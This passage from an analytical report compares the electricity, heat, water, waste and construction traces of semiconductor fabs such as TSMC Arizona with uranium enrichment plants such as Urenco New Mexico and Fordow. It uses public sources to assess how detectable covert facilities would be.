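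Modern commercial plants use about a tenth as much. Urenco's *GRI Content Index 2025* (2026), a sustainability disclosure, gives 33 kWh per SWU for the whole company, including fuel for heating and vehicles, or about 31 for electricity alone. Habib lists a common Urenco machine at 40 SWU a year. At 33 kWh per SWU, that is about 150 watts per machine, including all the plant's services. Such a machine draws no more power than a P-2 and does eight times as much separative work.

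Urenco's sites in the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands together used 532 GWh of electricity in 2025, an average load of 61 MW. That is about half of what NIST expects a single Arizona fab to use. Urenco's consumption has fallen every year since 2019, when it was 585 GWh.

The New Mexico plant probably uses less electricity than its designers allowed for. They allowed 30 MW for 3.27 million SWU a year, which is 80 kWh per SWU, or 88 at the nominal output of 3 million SWU that the NRC also quotes. Both figures are well over twice Urenco's present average. The plant has since outgrown its original design. World Nuclear News' *Urenco to build new US enrichment plant capacity* gives it 64 cascades and about 4.3 million SWU a year, while the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) puts the capacity installed by 2023 at 4.9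 million, with another 0.7 million due by 2027.

At 31 kWh per SWU, producing 4.3 to 4.9 million SWU a year would take 15 to 17 MW. Scaling the design figure by the number of cascades, from 48 to 64, would give 40 MW. The lower range is more likely because it comes from metered use, although it assumes that New Mexico is close to the company average. Each cascade does about as much work as the design specified, roughly 67,000 SWU a year, so the difference between the estimates may be a safety margin in the design's power supply.

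Fordow's load has to be estimated from its machine count. At Habib's figure of 200 watts per centrifuge, the 2,976 machines originally planned would draw about 0.6 MW. That is probably too high for the centrifuges alone, since the IR-1 is a weaker model than the P-2, but ventilation and other services in the tunnels would add to the load. Even at double the estimate, Fordow would have used 1 percent as much electricity as Arizona phase 1.

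Fordow needed little power because it did very little separative work, not because it was efficient. If each machine produced 0.4 SWU a year, as the Federation of American Scientists estimate implies, the plant would use about 4,400 kWh per SWU. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer 2014), a Los Alamos National Laboratory lecture, assumes 1 SWU per machine at Natanz. At that rate, Fordow would use about 1,750 kWh per SWU, still dozens of times more than Urenco's plants.

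### The power signature that enrichment lost

Enrichment once required a great deal of electricity. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. Lighter molecules pass through slightly more often, so each passage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by less than half a percent. Even reactor fuel requires many hundreds of stages, and compressors must restore the gas's pressure at each one.

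Diffusion uses about 2,500 kWh per SWU. A diffusion plant with the capacity of the New Mexico design would need

3.27 million SWU × 2,500 kWh / 8,760 h ≈ 930 MW,

nearly the full output of a large power reactor. Demand on that scale is a strong signature, meaning an observable trace that helps to reveal a plant. It requires large power stations or transmission lines, and the plant must then get rid of the same amount of heat.

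The United States stopped enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion in 2013. Areva Enrichment Services' *Eagle Rock Enrichment Facility Environmental Report*, part of a licence application for a centrifuge plant in Idaho, records that the Portsmouth diffusion plant closed in May 2001. That left only the Paducah plant in Kentucky, which the company described as "electric power intensive" and expected to shut in June 2012. Paducah kept enriching uranium until 2013, three years after the New Mexico plant began production.

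Boyer says a centrifuge plant uses one-fiftieth as much electricity as a diffusion plant and lists this among the reasons centrifuges are harder to detect. With diffusion at 2,500 kWh per SWU, that ratio gives 50 kWh per SWU, which is between Urenco's present average and the New Mexico design. But the ratio applies to good commercial machines. Habib's P-2 plant would use one-seventh as much electricity as diffusion for the same work, and Fordow may have saved little or no electricity compared with diffusion.

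So better efficiency explains only part of the lost signature, and for a small covert plant the minimum size matters more. If anyone could build a diffusion plant small enough to produce only the 4,750 SWU for a bomb a year, it would draw about 1.4 MW at 2,500 kWh per SWU. In practice, weapons-grade uranium requires thousands of diffusion stages, each with its own compressor and cooler, and states that built such plants made them enormous. A centrifuge separates far more in one step, so a state can stop at a thousand machines, which draw too little power to stand out.

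### Heat and cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that enters either plant turns into heat, because neither product carries much energy away. A finished wafer leaves the fab at room temperature. Enriched uranium stores a trace of the energy spent on it, because separating a mixture takes a minimum amount of work. For a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium made from natural uranium, that minimum is about 0.013 kWh. Habib's centrifuges would use about 66,000 kWh to make the same kilogram, and practically all of it would heat the building.

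Phase 1 would therefore give off about 119 MW of heat from electricity and 17 MW from gas, or 136 MW in total. Most of the heat from the gas goes up exhaust stacks. The rest needs a large cooling system, which works in two steps:

1. Chillers cool water and send it through coils in the air stream and through the tools, where it picks up heat.
2. The chillers pass this heat, along with the heat from their own motors, to a second loop of water. Cooling towers release it to the outside air, mainly by evaporating some of the water.

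If the chillers use 20 MW of electricity, they have to move about 99 MW of heat. A large industrial chiller can move about 7 MW, so the fab would need around 14 of them, plus spares. TSMC reports that it switched 158 central chillers in its new fabs to less harmful refrigerants. NIST notes that the cooling towers in Arizona are big enough to appear in the site's air permit.

A commercial enrichment plant uses the same kinds of equipment on a smaller scale. The New Mexico design has cooling towers, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a lined basin for the water that operators drain from them to prevent mineral buildup. Urenco has four cooling towers at its British site and others in the Netherlands. At 30 MW or less, the New Mexico plant would release less than a quarter of the fab's heat.

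The 1,000-machine plant would give off about 200 kW of heat, roughly as much as 2,000 people at rest. A few rooftop air-conditioning units of the kind found on shops could remove it. The heat is also less concentrated than the fab's, which affects how the building looks in thermal images. The plant would release about 0.4 kW per square metre of centrifuge hall, and the fab about 2 kW per square metre of cleanroom from electricity alone.

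### Comparing plants of similar purpose

The "planned" loads below come from design or permit documents, and the "measured" load comes from company records. The "calculated" figure follows directly from published totals, while the "estimated" ones depend on an assumed energy use per machine or per SWU.

| Plant or company | Average electrical load (MW) | kWh per SWU |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, all sites, 2025 | 3,300 (calculated) | – |
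| Arizona, three fabs | 356 (planned) | – |
| Arizona phase 1 | 119 (planned) | – |
| Urenco, all sites, 2025 | 61 (measured) | 31 |
| New Mexico plant, original design | 30 (planned) | 80 |
| New Mexico plant, recent capacity | 15–17 (estimated) | 31 |
| Fordow, full original design | 0.6 (estimated) | 1,750–4,400 |
| 1,000-machine plant | 0.2 (estimated) | 350 |

Arizona phase 1 would use about 600 times as much electricity as the 1,000-machine plant. The small plant's annual supply, about 1.75 GWh, would run the fab for 15 hours. Most of that ratio reflects scale, since the New Mexico design uses 150 times as much electricity as the small plant.

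On the planned figures, the commercial fab needs about 4 times as much power as the commercial enrichment plant. The ratio rises to about 8 if the New Mexico enrichment plant actually uses 15 MW, and falls to about 3 if phase 1 of the fab needs only 85 MW and the enrichment plant needs its full 30 MW.

A fab that made only 100,000 AI chips a year would be a closer match for the 1,000-machine plant. Phase 1 would use about 4,300 kWh per wafer if it made 20,000 wafers a month on its planned load. At that rate, the 3,300 wafers needed for those chips would take about 14 GWh a year. That is an average load of 1.6 MW, eight times that of the 1,000-machine plant.

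That estimate assumes that a fab's power use falls in proportion to its output. NIST seems to have made the same assumption for a partly equipped phase 1, since its emissions estimate implies a load of about 83 MW, or 70 percent of the full figure. The assumption becomes less realistic as the fab gets smaller. Even a fab making 3,300 wafers a year would need the full set of tools, many of which would draw power while idle. Its load would be well above 1.6 MW, though probably far below 119 MW.

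## Ultrapure water and waste streams

Arizona phase 1 would take in about 18,000 cubic metres of city water a day, 75 times as much as the New Mexico enrichment plant. The fab's waste is also more varied. It includes acids, solvents, metals, fluoride sludge and exhaust gases, and nearly all of it soon leaves the site. An enrichment plant produces little waste except depleted uranium, which can stay on the site in steel cylinders for decades. The 1,000-machine plant would fill less than one of these cylinders a year.

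### How city water becomes ultrapure

City water contains dissolved salts, silica, chlorine, oxygen, bacteria and traces of organic matter. No single treatment removes all of these, so a fab uses several in series. The order varies from plant to plant, and some steps occur more than once.

1. Filtration removes particles. Activated carbon then takes out chlorine, which would damage the membranes in the next step, along with much of the organic matter.
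2. Reverse osmosis forces the water through a membrane that holds back nearly all the dissolved salts. The salts leave in a stream of reject water, so part of the intake never reaches a wafer.
3. Degassing draws out dissolved oxygen and carbon dioxide under vacuum. Oxygen left in the water would let a film of oxide grow on bare silicon during a rinse.
4. Ultraviolet light kills bacteria and breaks the remaining organic molecules into smaller fragments, many of them electrically charged.
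5. Ion exchange passes the water through beads of resin. The beads swap the remaining positive ions for hydrogen ions and the negative ones for hydroxide ions, which combine to form more water. They also catch the charged fragments from the ultraviolet step.

Very fine filters then remove any particles that the equipment itself has shed. The finished water circulates constantly past the tools, because bacteria grow in standing water.

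Tap water usually contains trace elements in parts per million. The Arizona fab reduces them to parts per billion or lower, according to AZ Big Media. One part per billion is one gram of impurity in a thousand cubic metres of water.

TSMC found that treated sewage from Taiwan's reclamation plants contained less organic carbon and fewer dissolved ions than the local tap water. After the company adjusted its purification systems for the reclaimed water, they used over 20 percent less of chemicals such as hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide.

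### Where a fab uses its water

NIST's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2024), which covers chip plants across the United States, divides a typical fab's water demand by purpose. Process water accounts for about 48 percent, and the fab purifies most of it for use in its tools. Cooling takes 23 percent, cleaning exhaust gases 20 percent, purification losses 9 percent, and ordinary uses such as toilets less than 1 percent.

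Fabs use most of their ultrapure water to rinse wafers. A wafer comes out of an acid bath or a wet etch with a film of chemicals on it, and the rinse has to dilute that film until almost nothing remains. Fabs also use ultrapure water when they polish each finished layer flat with an abrasive slurry. Some lithography machines hold a thin layer of it between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

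Fabs increasingly clean wafers one at a time instead of in batches, which takes more water per wafer, according to NIST. EUV lithography, however, can save water because one EUV exposure can replace several rounds of patterning, each with its own cleaning.

The US Semiconductor Industry Association puts ultrapure water use at 2,200 to 3,000 gallons (8.3 to 11.4 cubic metres) per 300-millimetre wafer, according to Real Estate Daily News. At 20,000 wafers a month, phase 1 would use 5,500 to 7,500 cubic metres a day. Applying NIST's 48 percent share to the fab's whole intake gives 8,600 cubic metres a day. The higher estimate is probably more accurate for a leading-edge fab, because its chips have more layers to clean than average.

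A fab's ultrapure water use can differ widely from its intake of city water because of recycling. Each cubic metre counts towards intake once, when it enters the site, but counts towards ultrapure use every time it is purified. Water from the final rinses is often cleaner than tap water, so it is well suited to being purified again. In 2025 TSMC took in 127 million cubic metres of tap water and about 23 million of treated municipal wastewater, and it recycled 319 million within its own sites. On average, it used each cubic metre about three times.

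A fab can use recycled water for purposes other than processing wafers. Orion's *Managing Arizona’s most precious resource* reports a 65 percent recycling rate at the Phoenix site, where the recycled water goes to the central chillers and air scrubbers. These need much lower purity than wafer rinsing does, and each cubic metre they reuse saves a cubic metre of city water.

### Intake and discharge in Arizona

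NIST expects phase 1 to draw 4.755 million gallons a day from the city of Phoenix and to send 3.8 million (14,400 cubic metres) to the sewers. Phases 2 and 3 would draw 5.70 and 6.84 million, bringing the total to 17.29 million. The total in the assessment was originally 14.624 million, but TSMC raised it on 3 June 2024, five days after publication.

These are planning figures rather than measurements. Each phase's intake is 20 percent larger than the one before, and each discharge is 80 percent of the intake. Company officials cited by AZBEX say the first fab uses about 4.75 million gallons a day, which is so close to the plan that they may be repeating the planned figure.

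The Arizona plan also allows a lot of water for one fab. The Texas Tribune (2026) gives an estimate of one to two million gallons a day for a typical North American chip plant. In 2025 TSMC used an average of 153.3 litres of water per mask layer (one patterned layer on one wafer), or 122.3 litres excluding new fabs. Assuming 80 mask layers, a wafer needs 10 to 12 cubic metres, compared with 27 under the Arizona plan.

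Part of this gap may come from the output assumed in the plan. If NIST's figure describes a fab making 28,000 wafers a month, like a phase of Fab 18, the allowance drops to about 20 cubic metres per wafer. Phoenix's hot, dry climate and an unfinished recycling system could account for some of the rest.

The reclamation plant due by June 2028 should cut the intake sharply. It will cover 15 acres (6 hectares), according to Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025). That is two-fifths of the plot of a whole fab in Taiwan. Bacteria will digest organic waste, filters and ion exchange will clean the water, and a brine concentrator will remove most of the water from what is left. NIST expected the plant to allow reuse of 95 percent or more, although its assessment gives the minimum as 90 percent in one passage. TSMC's more recent target is lower, starting at 85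 percent with a goal of up to 90 percent, according to AZBEX.

If the plant returned 95 percent of phase 1's wastewater to the fab, the daily intake would fall to

18,000 − (0.95 × 14,400) ≈ 4,300 m³.

AZBEX reports almost the same result, less than 1.2 million gallons (4,500 cubic metres), but with a recycling rate of 90 percent. One percentage is probably a share of the wastewater and the other a share of all the water the site uses. Either way, the fab would need about a quarter as much city water for the same number of wafers. Better recycling could not reduce the intake much further, because the fab would still have to replace the water that evaporates.

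### Checking the water figures against the heat

The planned intake exceeds the planned discharge by about 3,600 cubic metres a day, and most of that difference should evaporate from the cooling towers. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.43 megajoules, so this water would carry off

3,600,000 kg × 2.43 MJ/kg / 86,400 s ≈ 100 MW

of heat. The fab's planned electrical load is 119 MW, nearly all of which becomes heat. The water and electricity figures therefore fit together reasonably well.

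The match is approximate. Cooling towers lose some heat by warming the air, and the building's exhaust also removes heat. Some of the missing water evaporates in exhaust scrubbers or leaves in sludge and spent chemicals. The 80 percent discharge ratio may also be a rule of thumb, in which case the agreement could be partly coincidental.

An older intake figure fails the same check. NIST's assessment still contains a passage in which a partly equipped phase 1 takes in 4.02 million gallons a day and discharges 3.8 million. But the older site total of 14.624 million gallons a day fits a phase 1 intake of 4.02 million at full production, with the same 20 percent steps between phases. If 4.02 million is the full-production intake, only about 830 cubic metres a day could evaporate, enough to remove 23 MW of heat. That is far too little for a fab of this size, so the revised intake is more credible.

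TSMC's records provide a better test because they cover working fabs. Its overseas subsidiaries took in 18.2 million cubic metres of tap water in 2025 and discharged 15.0 million, or 83 percent, close to NIST's ratio. Across the whole company, intake exceeded discharge by 29 million cubic metres counting only tap water, and by 52 million counting treated municipal wastewater too. Evaporating those amounts over a year would remove an average of 2,300 to 4,000 MW of heat. TSMC's average electrical load of 3,300 MW falls within that range.

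### What leaves a fab as waste

Fabs keep their liquid wastes apart because mixtures are hard to treat and a single concentrated chemical may be worth selling. TSMC has 39 separate drainage systems. To collect ammonia in a more concentrated form, the company's engineers changed the drains and software on about 1,000 machines with 5,887 drainage points, TVBS News reported. This doubled the ammonia concentration, which made recovery easier.

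The table combines the treatment systems that NIST lists for Arizona with TSMC's account of its fabs in general.

| Waste | Main source | Treatment | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfuric acid | Wafer cleaning | Recovery on site or by outside firms | Acid for reuse |
| Other acids and alkalis | Cleaning and etching | Neutralisation | Salty water |
| Ammonia | Cleaning solutions | Degassing membranes, biological treatment | Ammonium sulfate |
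| Developer (tetramethylammonium hydroxide) | Washing away exposed photoresist | Separation and recycling | Recovered developer |
| Hydrofluoric acid | Etching, exhaust scrubbers | Reaction with calcium compounds | Calcium fluoride sludge |
| Polishing slurry, plating solutions | Flattening layers, making metal wiring | Coagulation, metal recovery | Silica and alumina solids, copper and cobalt bars |
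| Solvents | Photoresist, wafer cleaning | Recycling of liquids, burning of vapours | Recovered alcohol, carbon dioxide |
| Fluorinated gases | Etching, cleaning of deposition chambers | Destruction by heat or plasma, then wet scrubbing | Hydrofluoric acid, some untreated gas |

Fluoride sludge is bulky because treatment adds calcium, which combines with the dissolved fluoride to form a solid. Each kilogram of hydrofluoric acid yields nearly two kilograms of dry calcium fluoride, and the sludge that leaves the fab is heavier still because it holds water even after pressing. In Arizona, TSMC also stores wastewater with known PFAS, a group of very long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, in closed tanks until a contractor takes it away.

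The total weight of waste is easier to estimate than the weight of each type. In 2025 TSMC sent outside contractors 1.17 kilograms of waste per mask layer at its overseas fabs and 1.08 in Taiwan. With 80 layers on each wafer, phase 1 would send away

20,000 × 80 × 1.17 kg ≈ 1,900 tonnes

a month, or about 22,500 tonnes a year. That would fill three 20-tonne lorries a day. The company reports that 98 percent of its waste goes to some form of recovery, but recovery often takes place elsewhere, so the lorries are still necessary. NIST adds that no hazardous waste may stay at the Arizona site for more than 90 days under its present classification.

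The site's air permit sets limits for phases 1 and 2 together over any 12 months:

- 90 US tons (82 tonnes) each of volatile organic compounds, nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide
- 63 tons each of two size classes of fine particles
- 22.5 tons of hazardous air pollutants in total, with at most 9 tons of any one of them

The hazardous pollutants include hydrofluoric acid, hydrochloric acid and arsine, a toxic gas that contains arsenic. Every limit is exactly 90 percent of the threshold at which the site would count as a major source of pollution and need a stricter permit. The limits are therefore based more on the law than on the manufacturing process, and actual emissions could be much lower. NIST assumes that phase 3 will emit about as much as the first two phases combined, which would put the site over the threshold.

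The permit does not limit fluorinated greenhouse gases. NIST estimates the site's direct greenhouse gas emissions at 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, a unit that weights each gas by its warming effect. Burning natural gas in three fabs would account for only about 80,000 tonnes. Most of the rest probably comes from fluorinated gases, many of which warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. If the remaining emissions average 10,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, they amount to about 150 tonnes of gas. TSMC has committed to destroying at least 90 percent of its fluorinated gases, but NIST does not make clear whether its estimate already accounts for this.

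### Water and releases at an enrichment plant

No water touches the uranium during enrichment, so a centrifuge plant needs water mainly for cooling, cleaning and its staff. The NRC puts average use for the New Mexico design at 240 cubic metres a day and peak use at 2,040. The nearby town of Eunice was using about 5,600 cubic metres a day at the time. At average use, the plant would have added about 4 percent to the town's demand, while the first phase of the Arizona fab would have quadrupled it.

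The staff of 210 would use about 20 cubic metres of water a day. The original plan sent their sewage to septic tanks, but a later *Environmental Report* by Louisiana Energy Services, the licence applicant, describes a connection to Eunice's treatment works instead. Liquid from decontamination, laundry and similar work is treated and then evaporates from a lined basin. The basin would receive 2,130 cubic metres a year, as much as phase 1 of the fab would send to the sewer in three and a half hours. A second lined basin collects rain from the cylinder pad and water drained from the cooling towers.

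Removing 30 MW of heat by evaporation alone would take about 1,070 cubic metres of water a day, over four times the New Mexico plant's average use. The plant must therefore release most of its heat in other ways, such as by blowing air over coils, or run well below its planned load. Low water use is thus not evidence of low power use, although heavy evaporation does show that a plant has a lot of heat to remove.

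The 1,000-machine plant would evaporate only 7 cubic metres of water a day even if it removed all its heat by evaporation. With ordinary air conditioners it would evaporate none. Fifty workers would use about another 5 cubic metres a day at the rate planned for New Mexico.

Centrifuge plants also release very little uranium to the air. At 20 °C, uranium hexafluoride stays a gas only below roughly a tenth of atmospheric pressure, and above that it turns solid. The pipes in a cascade hall therefore run well below atmospheric pressure, so a leak lets air in instead of letting uranium out. If the gas meets moist air, it reacts to form hydrogen fluoride and a solid uranium compound that filters can catch. The New Mexico design passes air from potentially contaminated equipment through fine filters and treated carbon before it reaches the roof stacks.

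Urenco's European plants release less than 10 grams of uranium a year through such systems, according to the NRC. The New Mexico plant would process about 5,800 tonnes, so a release of 10 grams would be about two parts in a billion. The expected release of hydrogen fluoride is about 1 kilogram a year, while the air permit for the first two Arizona fabs would allow up to 9 tons of it. Laboratories can detect far smaller traces of uranium than a plant releases, but they need samples from the right place.

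### Depleted uranium and the cylinder pad

Most of the uranium that enters an enrichment plant leaves the cascades as tails, also called depleted uranium. At full production, the New Mexico design takes in 8,600 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride a year and turns it into up to 800 tonnes of enriched product and 7,800 tonnes of tails. About two lorries a week take the product to fuel factories. The tails stay on site until the owner finds a buyer or a way to dispose of them.

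The plant stores the tails as a solid in steel cylinders 1.2 metres across and 3.8 metres long, each holding up to 12.5 tonnes. At full production, it would fill 627 cylinders a year. The cylinders rest two high in concrete saddles on an outdoor pad, which starts with space for about 1,600 and can grow to 9 hectares. At that size, the pad could hold 15,727 cylinders and would cover 2.6 times the area of the three centrifuge buildings.

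The figure of 15,727 is an upper limit, based on a full 30 years of production from every part of the plant. The NRC expected 12,592, because the owner would shut down the cascades in stages before the licence expired. Sales or disposal of the tails would reduce the number further.

A small covert plant would need no such pad. Scaling the New Mexico figure by separative work gives

627 × 4,750 / 3,270,000 ≈ 0.9 cylinders a year.

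A direct calculation from the uranium gives a slightly lower number. In Habib's example, each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium leaves about 228 kilograms of uranium in the tails, so 25 kilograms leave 5,700. Uranium makes up 68 percent of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so the tails weigh 8.4 tonnes in that form and fill two-thirds of a cylinder. This figure is more reliable because tails are not proportional to separative work when the enrichment level changes. After 30 years, the plant would have filled only about 20 cylinders, which would take up about 115 square metres at New Mexico's spacing.

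A fab that made 100,000 AI chips a year would produce more waste than the other plants in the table, which scales phase 1 down to the 3,300 wafers the fab would need. The fab waste is material that goes to outside contractors, and the enrichment waste is depleted uranium hexafluoride.

| Plant | City water (m³ a day) | Main waste (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona phase 1 | 18,000 (planned) | 22,500 (estimated) |
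| Fab making 3,300 wafers a year | 250 (estimated) | 310 (estimated) |
| New Mexico plant | 240 (planned) | 7,800 (planned) |
| 1,000-machine plant | up to 12 (estimated) | 8.4 (estimated) |

The water figure, like the power estimate for such a small fab, is probably too low. The waste figure should scale better, because a fab uses up most of its chemicals as wafers pass through the tools. By these estimates, the small fab would produce nearly 40 times as much waste by weight as the 1,000-machine plant, and it would have to treat, store or remove many different chemicals instead of one.

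## Construction time and construction traces

Large fabs and large enrichment plants take about equally long to build. Arizona phase 1 went from groundbreaking to volume production in about three and a half years, and the New Mexico enrichment plant took nearly four to start enriching uranium. Much of the work in that time was indoors, where outside observers can learn little about it. How long the work is visible from outside is therefore more useful for detection. It was visible for about 20 months at two large fabs and about six months at North Korea's new enrichment building in Yongbyon.

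### The stages of building a fab

A fab goes up in six stages, which overlap.

| Stage | Main work | Visible outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Earthworks | Clearing, levelling, drainage, foundations | Bare ground, pits, haul roads |
| Frame | Columns, cleanroom slab, roof trusses | Cranes and, from above, the internal layout |
| Cleanroom fit-out | Filters, wall panels, raised floor, ducts | Stacked materials, workers' vehicles |
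| Utilities | Cooling, water treatment, gas and power supply | Cooling towers, tanks, gas plants, substations |
| Tool installation | Moving in and connecting the process tools | Lorries and crates |
| Qualification | Test wafers, adjustments, customer approval | Cooling towers in steady use |

A fab is easiest to identify while its frame is going up. Until the roof is on, an overhead image can show the subfab and the thick slab with its grid of air holes, which few other factories have. Afterwards a fab looks much like any other very large industrial building, apart from the utilities around it. Some of these utilities are finished late. In May 2024, when phase 1 was nearly complete, NIST listed its specialty gas system and hazardous waste building as still under construction.

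Tool installation leaves few outdoor traces. Each Arizona phase has about 1,000 tools, none of which would be visible from outside, according to NIST. NIST allows about three lorries per "tool set". If that means one tool with its supporting equipment, a phase needs 3,000 lorry loads, which would take just over a year at NIST's rate of eight equipment deliveries a day. Another 17 lorries a day would bring other supplies, so tools would account for less than half of the lorry traffic.

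Qualification is slow because a wafer spends months in the fab. Engineers who change an early step may wait weeks or months to learn whether the finished chips work better. Customers then have to approve their own designs on the new line.

### The Arizona fabs

Phoenix rezoned the site from ranch land in October 2020, and TSMC bought it that December. Workers moved protected cacti to a nursery in March 2021 and began building phase 1 in April. The first tools arrived 20 months later, in December 2022. According to TSMC, high-volume production started in the fourth quarter of 2024, 42 to 44 months after construction began.

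TSMC originally planned full production for 2024 but moved the target to 2025. Fortune (2024) attributes the delay to labour problems, which eased after an agreement with the construction unions in late 2023. Production began shortly before the revised date.

Phase 2 has taken much longer. Construction began in February 2022, with production first planned for 2026. TSMC later delayed this to 2027 or 2028, and NIST's assessment used 2028. In January 2026 the company brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reported. On that schedule, phase 2 would take 65 to 70 months from the start of construction to production.

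Constructing the building caused only part of the delay. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) says the structure was complete in 2025, but Chen reported that tools would not start moving in until the fourth quarter of 2026, leaving the finished shell without its main equipment for at least nine months. This gap lengthened the project but produced almost no visible change for an observer to detect.

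A builder's finances can delay a fab even further. Intel announced two fabs in Ohio in January 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. It has since postponed production to 2030, partly because of its financial troubles.

TSMC broke ground on phase 3 in April 2025, at a ceremony described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*. Chen dates phase 3's tool installation to September 2027. Focus Taiwan gave 2026, but that matches the schedule for phase 2, so it may have confused the two fabs. TSMC was preparing the site for a fourth fab by July 2026 and broke ground on a fifth on 4 December. Some part of the site has been under construction since April 2021.

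### A faster fab in Japan

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, took about 32 months from the start of construction in April 2022 to volume production at the end of 2024. The builder finished the outer walls in December 2023. Chip plants often take three years, according to the Taipei Times (2024), although TSMC had built faster than that in Taiwan.

Most of Kumamoto's time advantage over Arizona phase 1 came after the shell was ready. Both fabs reached tool installation about 20 months after construction began. Kumamoto then needed about 12 months to reach volume production, while Arizona needed 22 to 24.

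The Taipei Times gives several reasons for the speed:

- The builder, Kajima, hired 7,000 workers from across Japan and ran the site day and night. One labour supplier said that a job normally worth 30,000 yen paid 50,000 there.
- The Japanese government agreed to pay about half of the roughly $8 billion cost and did so quickly. In Arizona, TSMC had to wait for its subsidies.
- The town had set aside the land in 2018 for Sony, which already made camera sensors nearby. Sony became a shareholder in the fab and helped it obtain water, electricity, engineers and permits.

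Kumamoto's 12- to 28-nanometre chips are also easier to make than Arizona's, because they have fewer layers and do not need EUV lithography. Kumamoto is therefore weak evidence for how fast anyone could start up a leading-edge fab. Its chips would still count as advanced under the 28-nanometre limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Building faster made the site more conspicuous. Residents called it the "nightless castle" because work continued around the clock. The surge of workers into a town of 44,000 people jammed local roads and caused a housing shortage, and some workers had to commute for an hour.

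### Huawei's sites in Shenzhen

Satellite images obtained by the Financial Times showed three chip plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, developing rapidly after construction started in 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. The newspaper linked all three plants to the Chinese technology company Huawei and reported that Huawei itself ran one of them, to make 7-nanometre processors for phones and AI.

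heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* relays that this plant had reportedly begun operating by 2025, about three years after construction started. That is close to the Kumamoto figure, but "operating" may mean much less than volume production.

The trade newspaper DIGITIMES disputes who runs the plant, citing sources who say it probably belongs to a company called SWX. The operator's identity depends on what people told reporters, so it is much less certain than the construction date.

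### Traces around the Arizona site

Preparing the land around the Arizona fabs was a large construction project in itself. NIST describes the following works:

- The city built three arterial roads, a frontage road and a water pump station.
- The state built two motorway interchanges, with new bridges, between September 2022 and September 2023.
- The power company's lines crossed the site when TSMC bought it, and they now run over neighbouring state land.
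- TSMC built the 53-acre drainage channel in concrete. It is more than 90 metres across at its widest point and diverts stormwater into a wash along the site's western edge.
- Two suppliers built the bulk gas plants.

Some of these works reflect the location more than the product. The channel is there because the desert floods, and the city expected the roads to serve other development too. A fab on an established industrial estate might need neither. Gas plants are better evidence of a fab, because a large fab needs a constant supply of very pure nitrogen and other gases wherever it is built.

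TSMC's Arizona project also needs more than 600 permits, covering structures, machinery, hazardous materials and the environment. TSMC had obtained most of them by May 2024. The permits make the project unusually well documented. A state hiding a fab would not publish any permits, but it would find the physical construction work harder to avoid.

The highest published figure is nearly 12,000 construction workers on site each day. AZ Big Media quotes TSMC Arizona's president giving it at a ceremony to mark the completion of the second fab's frame. Construction Briefing's *Taiwanese chip firm sends more workers to speed up construction* also gives 12,000, excluding the extra specialists TSMC was sending from Taiwan to install equipment. Neither article calls this the peak. TSMC later put the daily workforce at nearly 10,000 and expected more than 20,000 people to work on construction over the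 life of the three-fab project.

Those 12,000 workers were building two fabs, which together would need about 4,200 people a day to operate, including outside contractors. Construction brought nearly three times as many people to the site as production would. Roland Murphy of AZBEX counted more than 20 cranes there at times. According to NIST, the buildings are visible from houses about 2.5 kilometres away and from nearby highways and hiking trails.

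Enrichment plants take far fewer people to build than fabs. Urenco's next expansion in New Mexico, which adds 24 cascades, will support 300 to 600 jobs at peak construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco breaks ground for new enrichment capacity*. That is at most a tenth of the Arizona workforce per fab. The gap would be smaller for a new site, since the New Mexico plant already has roads, power and support buildings.

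### Commercial enrichment plants

Construction in New Mexico began on time in August 2006, but the plant started up late. The plan reviewed by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission called for the first cascade to be running in October 2008, 26 months after construction began. Workers installed the first centrifuge in 2009, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that uranium entered the first cascade on 25 June 2010. That was 46 months after construction began, a slightly longer wait than for Arizona phase 1.

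The plan for Urenco USA's enrichment plant called for full output in 2013, but phased construction finished only by 2016, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Urenco USA feeds UF6 into new U.S. commercial enrichment cascade*.

A Chinese plant at Emeishan started enriching sooner after its outdoor work ended. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023* (2023) traces its construction from local government documents and satellite images. Work had stopped by February 2016 and resumed in 2019, and major building work was complete around November 2021. Trial production began as early as January 2023, after about 14 months of indoor work, comparable to the 12 months at Kumamoto. The plant probably has a capacity of 1.5 to 2 million SWU a year, about half that of the New Mexico design.

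### Natanz and Fordow

Iran began building at Natanz in 2001. Workers dug pits, built the halls inside them and had largely covered the roofs with earth by about 2004. An exile group revealed the site in August 2002, while the halls were still open to the sky. Iran did not begin feeding uranium into the main plant's cascades until 2007, about six years after construction began, partly because it suspended enrichment work for about two years under an agreement with European governments.

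Fordow also took at least five years. In November 2009 the IAEA reported that commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Iran told inspectors that the enrichment project there began only in the second half of 2007. Enrichment began in December 2011, more than two years after the plant became public.

Tunnelling hides the finished hall, but it leaves spoil, the rock that workers dig out. Fordow's planned main hall encloses about 16,000 cubic metres. Rock takes up more space once broken, and if it swells by half, the hall alone would produce

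16,000 m³ × 1.5 = 24,000 m³

of spoil. That would fill 2,400 lorries carrying 10 cubic metres each, or cover 1.2 hectares to a depth of 2 metres. The entrance tunnels would add more. An underground fab with the volume estimated for phase 1 would produce over 90 times as much, about 2.25 million cubic metres. A hall for 1,000 centrifuges, at 500 square metres and the same height as Fordow's, would produce less than a sixth of Fordow's total.

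### The new building at Yongbyon

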